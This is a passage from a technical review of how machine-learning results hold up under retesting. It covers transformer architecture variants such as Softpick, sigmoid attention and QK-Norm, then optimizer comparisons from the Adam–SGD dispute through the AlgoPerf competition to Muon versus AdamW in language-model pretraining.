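The ranking among the seven doesn't depend on the baseline run. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and the three variants with QK-Norm took the top three places, which would happen by chance once in 35 times. Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* that QK-Norm makes training less sensitive to the learning rate. The larger models in this comparison used the learning rate of the smaller ones, so QK-Norm may have helped partly by compensating for a poorly chosen rate.

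All the 3-billion-parameter models were also trained on fewer than eight tokens per parameter, compared with 19 for the smaller models and about 20 in the usual compute-optimal recipe. The results may not hold after longer training.

### Different formulas under the same names

In several cases, including Softpick, their most successful variant, Zhao and colleagues tested formulas that differ from the published ones. Those results therefore don't show whether the published tricks work.

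Standard attention turns relevance scores into weights with a function called softmax. If *x*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, its weight is

softmax(*x*)ᵢ = *e*^(*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *e*^(*x*ⱼ)

The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so attention can't ignore everything. Models often respond by putting a lot of weight on an unimportant token, usually the first one. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed a function that allows weights of exactly zero:

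softpick(*x*)ᵢ = ReLU(*e*^(*x*ᵢ) − 1) / Σⱼ |*e*^(*x*ⱼ) − 1|

Every token with a score of zero or below gets no weight. Its score still counts in the denominator, so training can still adjust it. Zhao and colleagues instead used

ReLU(softmax(*x*)ᵢ − 1/*n*)

where *n* is the number of tokens that attention can choose from. This version removes every token whose softmax weight is below average. With four scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the original formula gives weights of about 0.73, 0.20, 0 and 0, while the version in the retest gives 0.39, 0, 0 and 0. If all the scores are negative, the original switches attention off completely, but the altered version still gives weight to the highest-scoring tokens unless all the scores are equal.

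Softpick's inventors had found that it did poorly in larger models. At 340 million parameters, its training loss was within 0.004 of softmax's. At 1.8 billion, the loss was 0.12 higher, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell from 49.4 to 43.5 percent. About a fifth of the attention units in the larger model still produced almost no output at the end of training. The gain that Zhao and colleagues report came from a new, related function, so it doesn't show that the published Softpick transfers to models with more than a billion parameters.

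The difference matters even more for sigmoid attention, the worst performer in the retest. Ramapuram and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 without comparing it with the others:

weight = sigmoid(*x*ᵢ − log *n*)

Zhao and colleagues left out the fixed shift of log *n*, used a learned shift that started at zero, and divided the sigmoid's output by the sequence length *n*. A sigmoid can't exceed 1, so no token could get a weight above 1/1,024 in their 1,024-token training sequences. In the original formula, a token with a score of 10 gets a weight of about 0.96 at that length. The altered version can still favour one token by pushing all the other weights close to zero, but then the total weight is tiny and later layers have to amplify the output.

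Ramapuram and colleagues had already reported that an earlier method of dividing by *n* did worse without a suitable shift and other adjustments. With their own formula, sigmoid attention averaged 49.5 percent at 1 billion parameters, compared with 49.4 for softmax. At 7 billion parameters, with an extra normalization layer in both models, sigmoid averaged 59.6 and softmax 59.0. Their main goal was speed, so equal accuracy was a success by their standard. The sigmoid version trained 1.13 times as fast at 7 billion parameters.

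Hyper-Connections replace the single residual connection with several parallel streams. Zhao and colleagues say they tested a reduced version, with two streams and without the step that mixes the streams before each layer, because their shared code didn't support that step. The reduced version's failure is weak evidence against the full method. They compare this failure with a reported success in a 671-billion-parameter model, but *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports gains in much smaller models, including a 7-billion-parameter model in which four streams lowered the loss from 2.581 to 2.559.

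The result for attention residuals is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues checked their code line by line against the published equation. But *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the method's learned vectors as starting at zero, while the retest started them at random values. The retest also divided the relevance scores by the square root of the layer width. At a width of 2,048, this makes the scores 45 times smaller, which may have made it harder for the model to favour particular layers. Nobody has tested whether these details caused the six-point loss. The method does work in at least some large models. The 93-layer Kimi K3 uses it, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), as does the 80-billion-parameter model described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026).

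### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

Zhao and colleagues chose benchmark accuracy as their main measure because they believed pretraining loss can hide serious failures. Their best example is sigmoid attention. Its loss was only 2.4 percent above the baseline's, but its accuracy was 16 points lower.

| Model (1.2B) | Validation loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
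| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 32.2% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 2.563 | 42.1% |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 | 42.2% |

A 2.4 percent difference in loss is large, although they argue that a ranking by loss would have placed sigmoid attention and Scalable-Softmax near the baseline. With the exponent of 0.05 from the previous section, the baseline could reach sigmoid attention's loss with about 1.6 times less compute. A researcher who looked only at the loss would still have rejected both methods, but wouldn't have known how badly they would do on the benchmarks.

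Zhao and colleagues say sigmoid attention fails because it spreads attention too widely. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, a benchmark that often requires a model to find one particular word earlier in the passage, fell from 42 percent to almost zero. Their explanation is plausible, but their figures for individual benchmarks are inconsistent with their averages. They report losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other 11 benchmarks. Even if every one of those losses were 8 points, the average drop would be about 11 points, not the 16 they report. For Scalable-Softmax, they describe drops of 1.4 to 2.5 points on nearly every benchmark, which can't produce an average drop of 6.2 points.

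The gap may also have a simpler cause, which is sequence length. Both formulas contain the sequence length *n*, which was always 1,024 in training and in the validation loss measurements. Benchmark questions are often shorter. If the code used each question's actual length, a 100-token question would have made the sigmoid weights about ten times larger than in training. It would also have made Scalable-Softmax's attention less sharp, because that method multiplies the scores by a learned number times log *n*. This would explain why the loss looked almost normal while the benchmark scores collapsed. Zhao and colleagues' version of Softpick also contains the length, but it only moves a small threshold. The explanation is untested, but fixing *n* at 1,024 during the benchmarks would be a simple check.

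Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, avoided this problem by setting *n* for each token to the number of tokens it could attend to, so training covered every value from 1 to 1,024. At 162 million parameters, his version lowered the loss by about 0.008, which is about the size of ordinary seed noise in other small models. His larger claim concerns long texts, where his models could find a piece of information at up to about ten times the training length. A retest limited to 1,024 tokens can't assess this benefit.

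Even if an error in handling length explains the 2026 result, models with the same pretraining loss can still perform differently on tasks. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained and fine-tuned more than 100 models of about ten designs. Three of them reached the same pretraining loss, 1.61. On SuperGLUE, the standard transformer scored 78.3, the Funnel Transformer 68.0 and the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention in its encoder, 58.9. Zhao and colleagues describe their own gap as several times larger than the one Tay and colleagues found, but these scores already differ by up to 19 points at equal loss. Tay and colleagues suggest that many SuperGLUE tasks require comparing two pieces of text within the encoder, which some designs can't do well.

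In the 2021 retest, the variants' ranking by loss had a correlation of 0.87 with their ranking by SuperGLUE score, but only 0.69 with their ranking on answering questions from memory. So loss is a good first filter for small changes, but much less reliable for changes to how tokens exchange information.

### Rankings that change with model size

Tay and colleagues tested whether an advantage at one model size persists at others. They trained models ranging from about 15 million to 40 billion parameters, by their count, with the same code and number of training steps. They found that the best design could change with size.

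The Evolved Transformer, a design found by automated search, did slightly better than the standard transformer in the smallest models but worse in the largest. Its loss was 2.45 against 2.47 in the smallest models, and 1.55 against 1.49 in the largest, where it also used more computation. Its SuperGLUE score went from 0.2 points ahead to 3.2 points behind.

Even a successful trick can have a scale-dependent gain. Tay and colleagues tested the gated feed-forward layer that Narang and colleagues called GeGLU:

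| Size | Standard transformer's loss | GeGLU's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.47 | 2.35 | −0.12 |
| Small | 2.02 | 1.97 | −0.05 |
| Base | 1.75 | 1.71 | −0.04 |
| Large | 1.61 | 1.56 | −0.05 |
| XL | 1.49 | 1.49 | 0.00 |

GeGLU's advantage in loss disappeared at about 2.9 billion parameters, although it still scored 1.4 points higher on SuperGLUE at that size. The tiny GeGLU model had about 60 percent more parameters than the standard one, which probably explains part of its large lead. Each result also comes from a single run, so the lack of a difference in loss at the largest size may be partly chance.

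Other designs fell behind more clearly. The Performer approximates attention using less computation, which grows in proportion to the length of the text. Going from the base to the large size improved its pretraining result by 2.7 percent, compared with 8.4 percent for the standard transformer. Tay and colleagues fitted a line to each design's loss as computation grew, and the standard transformer's loss fell fastest. They advise caution before spending heavily on a model with a very different form of attention, but say that people who only need small models can still use designs that work best at small sizes.

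They also admit that some of their scaling choices were poor. They enlarged the biggest Switch Transformer in a way they call suboptimal, and they warn readers not to rely on that result. Designs that share weights between layers were difficult to enlarge without a huge increase in computation. A design can therefore fall behind because nobody has found a good way to enlarge it.

### Whether fixed settings penalize new methods

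Both retests kept the hyperparameters fixed for almost every variant. This prevents a trick from getting more tuning than the baseline, but it can favor the baseline instead. Narang and colleagues took their settings from T5, whose developers had chosen them for a nearly standard transformer. A new method might need a different learning rate or different initial weights, and it would then lose to a baseline whose settings already suited it.

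Narang and colleagues replied that a useful improvement should work without special settings. They also argued that if the settings were the main problem, they should have happened to suit at least a few methods, yet very few variants improved. This second argument isn't very strong, because the settings weren't random. They were most likely to suit the variants closest to the baseline, which are also the ones that did well, so the result is also consistent with the settings being the main problem.

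Narang and colleagues' better evidence comes from trying to improve one method, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same block of layers to the text repeatedly. Its inventors had reported better results than the standard transformer. With the shared settings, its loss after the first eighth of training was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. They tried 25 configurations, changing the number of repetitions, the learning rate schedule and other settings. Only two improved on the first attempt, and the best reached 2.265. Both did so by cutting the repetitions from 16 to 2 and making the model slightly larger, which removed most of what made the method distinctive. However, the Universal Transformer had far fewer parameters than the baseline, and failing to fix one method doesn't show that tuning would not have helped the others.

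The team made one exception to its rule: it replaced T5's usual optimizer with Adam for Fixup and ReZero, two methods that change how training starts, because their results differed so much between the two optimizers. Neither method beat the baseline in pretraining, even with Adam.

Zhao and colleagues defended fixed settings by arguing that tuning each method would bring back the unequal effort they wanted to remove. They also pointed out that QK-Norm and Softpick had improved the model without any tuning. But they accepted that their conclusions apply only to the shared recipe. LayerScale, for example, multiplies each layer's output by a number that starts at 0.0001, and its inventors had adjusted their other settings to suit this value. Zhao and colleagues suggested that the layers may have started too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens.

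A method can also need a second change to the architecture, in which case a retest with a fixed architecture would miss its benefit. Ramapuram and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with sigmoid attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Training was slightly unstable, and the average score was 48.2 percent, a point below the softmax model. After they added a normalization layer to both models, sigmoid attention scored 50.2 percent and softmax 49.4 percent.

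Giving every method the same tuning budget would be fairer, but it would take a lot of compute. Zhao and colleagues needed about 16 hours to train each 1.2-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight chips. Ten trial runs for each of the 19 variants and the baseline would take one such machine more than four months. Testing with fixed settings takes less compute, but it only shows what an engineer can expect from adding a trick to an existing recipe and changing nothing else.

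Developers of new models can use the same kind of test to find the few changes that suit their own recipe. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an open language model, tested changes one at a time on a well-tuned baseline with 1.5 billion parameters. The two that stood out were the optimizer AdEMAMix, which lowered the training loss from about 2.037 to 2.002, and the activation function xIELU, which lowered it from the same baseline to 1.997. *Apertus* then combined all the changes that had helped. At 3 billion parameters, the combination matched the baseline's final loss with 30 to 40 percent fewer tokens. If each token took the same compute to process, this is a compute multiplier of about 1.4 to 1.7.

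## Adam and its rivals under equal tuning budgets

The transformer retests kept the training settings fixed and changed the architecture. Fixed settings don't work for comparing optimizers, because a learning rate that suits one can ruin training with another. Each optimizer needs its own settings, so the outcome can depend on the tuning budget. In the late 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether Adam, the method that AdamW adapts, was better than the older stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Much of the disagreement came from how they had tuned the two.

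### How Adam can reproduce SGD

SGD is gradient descent with a new random batch of examples at each step. People usually add momentum, a running total *u* of past gradients:

*u* ← γ*u* + *g*

*w* ← *w* − η*u*

γ is often set to 0.9, so the influence of an old gradient fades by 10 percent per step. If the gradient stays the same, *u* builds up to ten times the gradient's size and the weight moves faster. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the gradients mostly cancel out in *u*.

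Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square:

*m* ← β₁*m* + (1 − β₁)*g*

*v* ← β₂*v* + (1 − β₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − η*m* / (√*v* + ε)

Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, which matters mainly early in training. Dividing by √*v* evens out the step sizes, as in AdamW. The constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, is meant only to prevent division by zero, but a large ε changes what Adam does.

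Suppose one weight has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001. With the usual ε, both move by about η per step. With ε at 100, √*v* hardly matters, and the steps are about 0.001η and 0.00001η. The first weight now moves 100 times as far as the second, exactly as it would under SGD. In general, when ε is much larger than √*v*,

η*m* / (√*v* + ε) ≈ (η/ε)*m*

This is SGD with momentum, with β₁ in place of γ and a learning rate of (1 − β₁)η/ε.

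A fully tuned Adam can't do worse than SGD with momentum, because a thorough search would include settings that make the two almost identical. If Adam does worse in an experiment, the search missed those settings. But we can't tell from this argument how many trial runs it takes to find them.

### The dispute over Adam's test error

*The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) advised people to reconsider using Adam, AdaGrad and RMSProp, adaptive methods that rescale each weight's step. On one image task and three language tasks, SGD did better on new data, sometimes even when the adaptive methods had fitted the training data more closely. On CIFAR-10 photographs, SGD's test error was 7.65 percent, compared with 9.60 percent for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. The gap was much smaller on a sentence-parsing task, where SGD's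 best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. Wilson and colleagues also built an artificial problem in which SGD classifies every new example correctly, while AdaGrad gives them all the same label.

"The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning" gave every optimizer a similar amount of tuning, trying at least five learning rates and several ways of lowering the rate during training. But it left the other settings, including ε, at their defaults, so the search excluded the settings that would have made Adam behave like SGD.

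Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tested whether a realistic tuning budget was enough to find the settings at which a more general optimizer reproduces a simpler one. They compared six optimizers on three image tasks and one language task, tuning all the main settings of each with 50 or 100 trial runs per optimizer. In some preliminary searches, ε ranged from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰. Within the margin of error, no optimizer did worse than a simpler one it could reproduce.

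The choice of optimizer mattered more on some tasks than on others. All six optimizers did about equally well with a small network on CIFAR-10. For a transformer language model, Adam reached the target in 60 percent of the steps that SGD with momentum took. The best values of ε on the four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. On ImageNet, Choi and colleagues got their best result, 77.1 percent accuracy, with NAdam, a variant of Adam. This beat the 76.5 percent that another team had published for SGD with momentum, but it used an ε of 9,475, almost a trillion times Adam's usual value, which made NAdam close to a form of SGD.

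They then reran the CIFAR-10 comparison with the code that Wilson and colleagues had released. When they tuned only the learning rate, Adam and RMSProp again did worse than SGD. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. Adam's final search range for ε ran from a million to ten billion. Values that large far outweigh √*v* in the denominator, so Adam probably matched SGD because it was behaving like SGD with momentum, and the tie isn't evidence that dividing by √*v* helps on this task.

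A further experiment is stronger evidence against the 2017 conclusion. Using their own code, Choi and colleagues searched more widely for a good learning rate schedule but kept Adam's other settings as they were in Wilson and colleagues' experiments. This change alone made all the optimizers perform equally well, so Adam's higher test error on CIFAR-10 depended on the schedule.

### How much tuning is available

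Choi and colleagues chose a separate search range for each optimizer on each task, usually after a preliminary round of trials. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019), Teja S, Mai and colleagues objected that someone with a new task wouldn't know which range to choose. They gave each optimizer one search range for all nine of their tasks. To set it, they ran a wide random search on the tasks, kept the settings that came within 20 percent of the best result, and fitted a probability distribution to them. They then calculated the expected best result for each tuning budget.

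At every budget, Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result. The SGD variants were on average about 20 percent worse than this version of Adam at small budgets and 10 percent worse at large ones. With few trials, tuning all of Adam's settings was a poor choice, but with many it came within 2 to 3 percent of tuning the learning rate alone.

The design of the search may explain part of the difference from Choi and colleagues. For Adam to reproduce SGD, its learning rate has to rise in proportion to ε. Choi and colleagues searched over the ratio of learning rate to ε, which makes good pairs easy to find. Teja S and colleagues drew the two independently and capped ε at 1, so their search would rarely have paired a large ε with a suitable learning rate. Their result describes what a user can expect without expert knowledge, but they didn't count the effort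 of fitting the search ranges, and they fitted them on the same tasks they used for the comparison.

### Fifteen optimizers and 53,760 runs

Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2021) listed over a hundred published optimizers in *Descending through a Crowded Valley*. That was too many to compare, so they picked 15 of the most popular, including SGD with and without momentum, Adam, RMSProp and newer variants such as RAdam, AdaBound and AdaBelief. They had not invented any of these methods, and they thought the field needed a comparison by outsiders.

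They used eight problems: an artificial mathematical function, two networks that learn to generate images, four image classifiers, and a network that predicts the next character of *War and Peace*. Each optimizer had four tuning budgets:

- one setting, using the default values
- 25 trial runs with randomly drawn settings
- 50 such runs
- 75 runs, with the last 25 drawn from a narrower range around the best earlier results

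They combined each budget with four learning rate schedules. One kept the rate constant, one lowered it smoothly, one lowered it and repeatedly raised it again, and one raised it, held it steady and then lowered it. This made 15 × 8 × 4 × 4 = 1,920 configurations. They repeated the best setting of each configuration with ten seeds, which brought the total to 53,760 runs.

The best optimizer varied with the problem, the tuning budget and the schedule, and the newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Nesterov momentum, a variant of SGD with momentum, often beat Adam on image classification, while RMSProp was consistently strong on *War and Peace*. Tuning with 50 trial runs improved results by a median of about 3.4 percent over default settings with a constant learning rate. With 75 runs and the schedule that raises, holds and lowers the rate, the median improvement was about 5.2 percent.

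Schmidt and colleagues found that trying several optimizers at their default settings and keeping the best worked about as well as using the same compute to tune one. Except on the two image-generation problems, running only Adam and AdaBound untuned and keeping the better result usually did about as well as the tuned methods. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that researchers should look for substantially different methods.

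The study tested only small problems. The slowest took about five and a half hours on a single older GPU, and none used ImageNet or a transformer. The study also left out matrix-based optimizers, which transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix instead of rescaling each entry separately. So it can't show whether such optimizers improve on Adam, or whether any optimizer has an advantage in training large language models.

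The shared random search may also have favoured some methods. When an optimizer's inventors gave no guidance, Schmidt and colleagues used similar search ranges for settings with similar names, although the best values can differ between methods. They didn't tune Adam's ε, so their Adam couldn't reproduce SGD as it could in Choi and colleagues' experiments. On each problem, all the optimizers used the same fixed batch size and strength of regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small).

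### Special optimizers for large batches

Retesting also raised doubts about LARS and LAMB, two optimizers that were already popular in prominent benchmarks and software libraries. Both are designed for training with very large batches, which engineers can spread over many chips to train faster in fewer steps. LARS adapts SGD with momentum and LAMB adapts Adam, both by normalizing each layer's update.

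Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) found in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check* that Nesterov momentum and Adam could match or exceed the results of LARS and LAMB at the same large batch sizes. LARS and LAMB did train networks quickly with large batches, but the earlier comparisons lacked a standard optimizer tuned well enough to show whether the extra normalization was necessary.

### A competition with fixed rules

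Supporters of any optimizer in these retests could object that the retesters had tuned it badly. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on the retests, accepted in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that such complaints could be justified. They also saw a conflict of interest in the usual practice of letting the inventors of a method control the baselines they compare it with. They proposed a competition, AlgoPerf, in which inventors would submit their own methods and choose their own search ranges. To set a standard for entrants to beat, they tuned eight existing optimizers, and NAdamW, a version of AdamW with Nesterov momentum, set the provisional record.

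MLCommons, an organization that runs machine-learning benchmarks, hosted the competition. Each entry had to train eight networks to fixed accuracy targets as quickly as possible. The tasks included predicting ad clicks, reconstructing medical scans, recognizing speech and translating text. Entrants could change the update rule, the learning rate schedule, the selection of data and the batch size, but not the network. They could tailor only the batch size by hand to a particular task. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* page says the organizers computed all the results themselves, on identical machines with eight graphics chips.

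The rules set up two tracks for tuning. In the external-tuning track, an entrant supplied one search range for all tasks, and the organizers drew five settings from it and scored the fastest run to reach the target. They repeated this five times with different seeds and took the median, so one lucky run couldn't decide the result. In the self-tuning track, an entry had to work without outside tuning, and any time it spent adjusting itself counted as training time. Entries also had to train modified versions of some networks, which discouraged entrants from fitting their methods to the known tasks.

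Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, reported the results of the first competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. Adam treats each weight separately, but Shampoo also uses how the gradients of different weights in a matrix vary together. This makes each step slower, so a win measured in time is more convincing than one measured in steps. Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track. It averages the weights over the course of training, so it needs no schedule for lowering the learning rate.

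The table gives training times as a share of the external track's time limit. Each track's baseline was a separately tuned version of NAdamW or a closely related optimizer.

| Task | Baseline, external tuning | Distributed Shampoo | Baseline, self-tuning | Schedule-Free AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement clicks | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Medical scans | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
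| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Speech, Conformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Speech, DeepSpeech | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Molecular properties | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Translation | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Shampoo was faster than the baseline on all seven tasks that both completed. Kasimbeg and colleagues put its average advantage at about 28 percent, which matches the reduction in the geometric mean of the training times in the table and means training was about 1.4 times as fast. The time saved ranged from about 5 percent on one speech task to more than 50 percent on the molecular property and vision transformer tasks.

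Schedule-Free AdamW's average gain of 8 percent is less clear-cut, because it was faster than its baseline on three tasks, slower on three and level on one. It was still the only self-tuning entry to beat the baseline, and it did so without a hand-planned learning-rate decay.

Both averages treat a missed target as one reached just after the time limit. Kasimbeg and colleagues warn that this penalty is weak. One entry, CASPR Adaptive, had the third-best average speedup despite earning a valid time on only four of the eight tasks. No entry reached every target, and only one reliably trained ResNet-50, one of the most thoroughly studied networks in the set.

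Shampoo's result is good evidence of a real gain, because its baseline was strong, its tuning budget was small and the organizers ran the tests. But Dahl and colleagues had included Distributed Shampoo among the eight optimizers they tuned in 2023, when NAdamW set the record. Shampoo's later win depended on a particular implementation and search range as well as the basic idea.

### The 2026 round

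In October 2026, the organizers published a new round of the self-tuning track in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026), which compared 13 entries on newer chips and added a small language model as a ninth task. An updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first. The runner-up was nominally AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of old gradients to AdamW. Its submitters had set this average to phase in over 500,000 steps, but the tasks ran for only roughly 8,000 to 113,000, so the average contributed little and the entry was effectively well-tuned AdamW.

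The table shows selected entries. PyTorch and JAX are two software frameworks for training networks.

| Entry | Rank | Score | Targets reached, of 9 | Rank with targets 10% easier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, updated (PyTorch) | 1 | 0.57 | 6 | 3 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 2 | 0.52 | 6 | 7 |
| NAdamW, earlier baseline (JAX) | 4 | 0.45 | 5 | 8 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, updated (JAX) | 5 | 0.44 | 5 | 1 |
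| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 0.42 | 4 | 4 |
| Muon (JAX) | 10 | 0.28 | 3 | 9 |
| Lion (PyTorch) | 11 | 0.28 | 4 | 10 |
| AdEMAMix, working as intended (PyTorch) | 12 | 0.25 | 3 | 2 |

AdEMAMix with its slow average switched on came twelfth overall but did very well on the language model, reaching the target in 27 percent of the time limit, compared with 38 percent for the entry that was effectively AdamW. This is consistent with its success in training the *Apertus* language model. The gain didn't transfer to most of the other tasks under a single group of settings.

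The ranking is sensitive to the implementation and the choice of targets. The updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first in PyTorch and fifth in JAX, and the two versions reached different targets. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 10 percent easier, AdEMAMix rose from twelfth to second and the AdamW lookalike fell from second to seventh. This shows that several low-ranked methods were close to their targets when time ran out. The second ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because a 10 percent change helps more on some tasks than on others.

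Muon, a matrix-based optimizer that many language-model developers have adopted since 2024, came sixth. Its score also depended heavily on its settings. Switching from the JAX version's settings to the PyTorch version's raised the score by 0.109, while changing the framework and dividing the work better among the chips together added only 0.029.

Kasimbeg and colleagues also measured how much Muon and NAdamW gain from tuning on each task separately. They ran 100 settings of each optimizer on all nine tasks and scored each run by dividing the time limit by the time it needed, which they estimated for some runs that didn't finish. With one setting for all the tasks, NAdamW averaged 0.99 and Muon 0.93. With the best of the 100 settings for each task, Muon averaged 1.97 and NAdamW 1.51, though choosing the best run for each task inflates both of these averages somewhat. Muon was therefore slightly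 worse than NAdamW when one setting had to work for every task, but about 30 percent faster when both were tuned for each task.

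## Optimizers for language-model pretraining and the dispute over scale

Muon needed separate settings for each task to do well in AlgoPerf, but this matters less to a company that is pretraining one large language model, because some tuning is worthwhile if the optimizer then saves enough compute. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) lists ten methods with the large speedups over AdamW that earlier papers had reported. The reported speedup was 2× for eight of them, including Sophia, MARS, Cautious AdamW and Muon, 1.4× for SOAP, and 3× for Dion.

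Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, claimed a 2× speedup for the Muon optimizer, which would roughly halve the cost of pretraining. According to Qiu and colleagues, Moonshot found the same gain in models from 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

### How Muon works

The gradients for a weight matrix *W* form a matrix *G* of the same shape. AdamW treats the entries of *G* as a long list of separate numbers. Muon first averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix *M*:

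*M* ← β*M* + (1 − β)*G*

It then replaces *M* with a related matrix, *UV*ᵀ, and uses that to update the weights:

*W* ← (1 − ηλ)*W* − η*UV*ᵀ

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. In the singular value decomposition *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, *U* and *V* contain a set of directions, and Σ contains the singular values, which measure how much *M* stretches an input along each direction. Muon keeps the directions and sets every singular value to 1.

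Suppose *M* has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. Muon's update, *UV*ᵀ, has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which leave both inputs unchanged, so its singular values are both 1. AdamW would divide each entry by its own typical size. With steady gradients, this gives the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which turn (1, 1) into (2, 2) but (1, −1) into (0, 0). AdamW's update therefore has no effect in the weaker direction, (1, −1), while Muon's is equally large in both.

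An exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates *UV*ᵀ with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplications. It divides *M* by its overall size to get a matrix *X*, and then repeats a short calculation. The simplest version is

*X* ← 1.5*X* − 0.5*XX*ᵀ*X*

This changes each singular value *s* to 1.5*s* − 0.5*s*³ and leaves the directions unchanged. In the example, the singular values start at 0.89 and 0.45. One round brings them to 0.98 and 0.63, and after four rounds both exceed 0.99. Practical versions add another term to get close to 1 in fewer rounds. Wen and colleagues use five rounds, while Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*) use 16 for extra precision.

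Muon's extra arithmetic can be small. Five rounds on a square matrix of width *d* increase the arithmetic needed to train that matrix by a fraction of about 5*d*/*B*, where *B* is the number of tokens in a batch. At a width of 2,048 and a batch of one million tokens, the increase is about 1 percent. Training time can increase by much more, because Muon needs the whole matrix at once and large models split their matrices across many chips.

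Muon usually trains only the matrices inside the network, and AdamW trains the rest, including the token embeddings and the output layer. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns, Moonshot multiplied Muon's update, *UV*ᵀ, by 0.2√max(*m*, *n*), as Zhao (2026) explains in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*. The entries of *UV*ᵀ have a typical size of 1/√max(*m*, *n*), so the rescaled entries are typically about 0.2, similar to those in AdamW's updates. This let Moonshot reuse AdamW's learning rates for Muon.

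SOAP and Shampoo also work on whole matrices. SOAP rotates the gradient to axes along which its rows and columns are roughly uncorrelated, runs Adam there, and rotates the result back. Shampoo without its running averages gives exactly Muon's *UV*ᵀ.

### Ten rivals against a well-tuned AdamW

Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers in Llama-style models of 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models at one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, named after a 2022 study of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data.

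They tuned each optimizer by coordinate descent. Starting from settings similar to those its inventors had used, they varied one hyperparameter at a time and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no single change helped. In one search for AdamW, the main changes were doubling the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises, and halving the batch size. The loss fell from 3.298 to 3.263. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, this improvement is equivalent to using about 1.2 times as much compute with the original settings.

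They ran this full search for six combinations of model size and data. For six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed across the first six. These were the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted formulas to the best values and extrapolated. They checked the formulas by running a full search for AdamW at that size, which improved on the predicted settings by no more than 0.003.

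Several papers that reported 2× speedups over AdamW, including those on MARS and Cautious AdamW, ran their AdamW baseline with the GPT-3 recipe's peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that raising only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. An optimizer's entire 2× speedup could therefore have come from a poorly tuned baseline.

Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which greatly lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. Wen and colleagues shuffled the data properly and found no significant speedup from Sophia in models below half a billion parameters.

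"Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them" fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss at different amounts of data. To calculate a rival optimizer's speedup, it used the curve to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match the rival's loss, then divided that by the number the rival had used. No rival exceeded 1.4×. Up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based optimizers Muon, SOAP, Kron and Scion were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Optimizers that rescale each entry of the gradient separately averaged less than 1.2×. Lion and Adam-mini, which need less memory, were at most 5 percent slower than AdamW.

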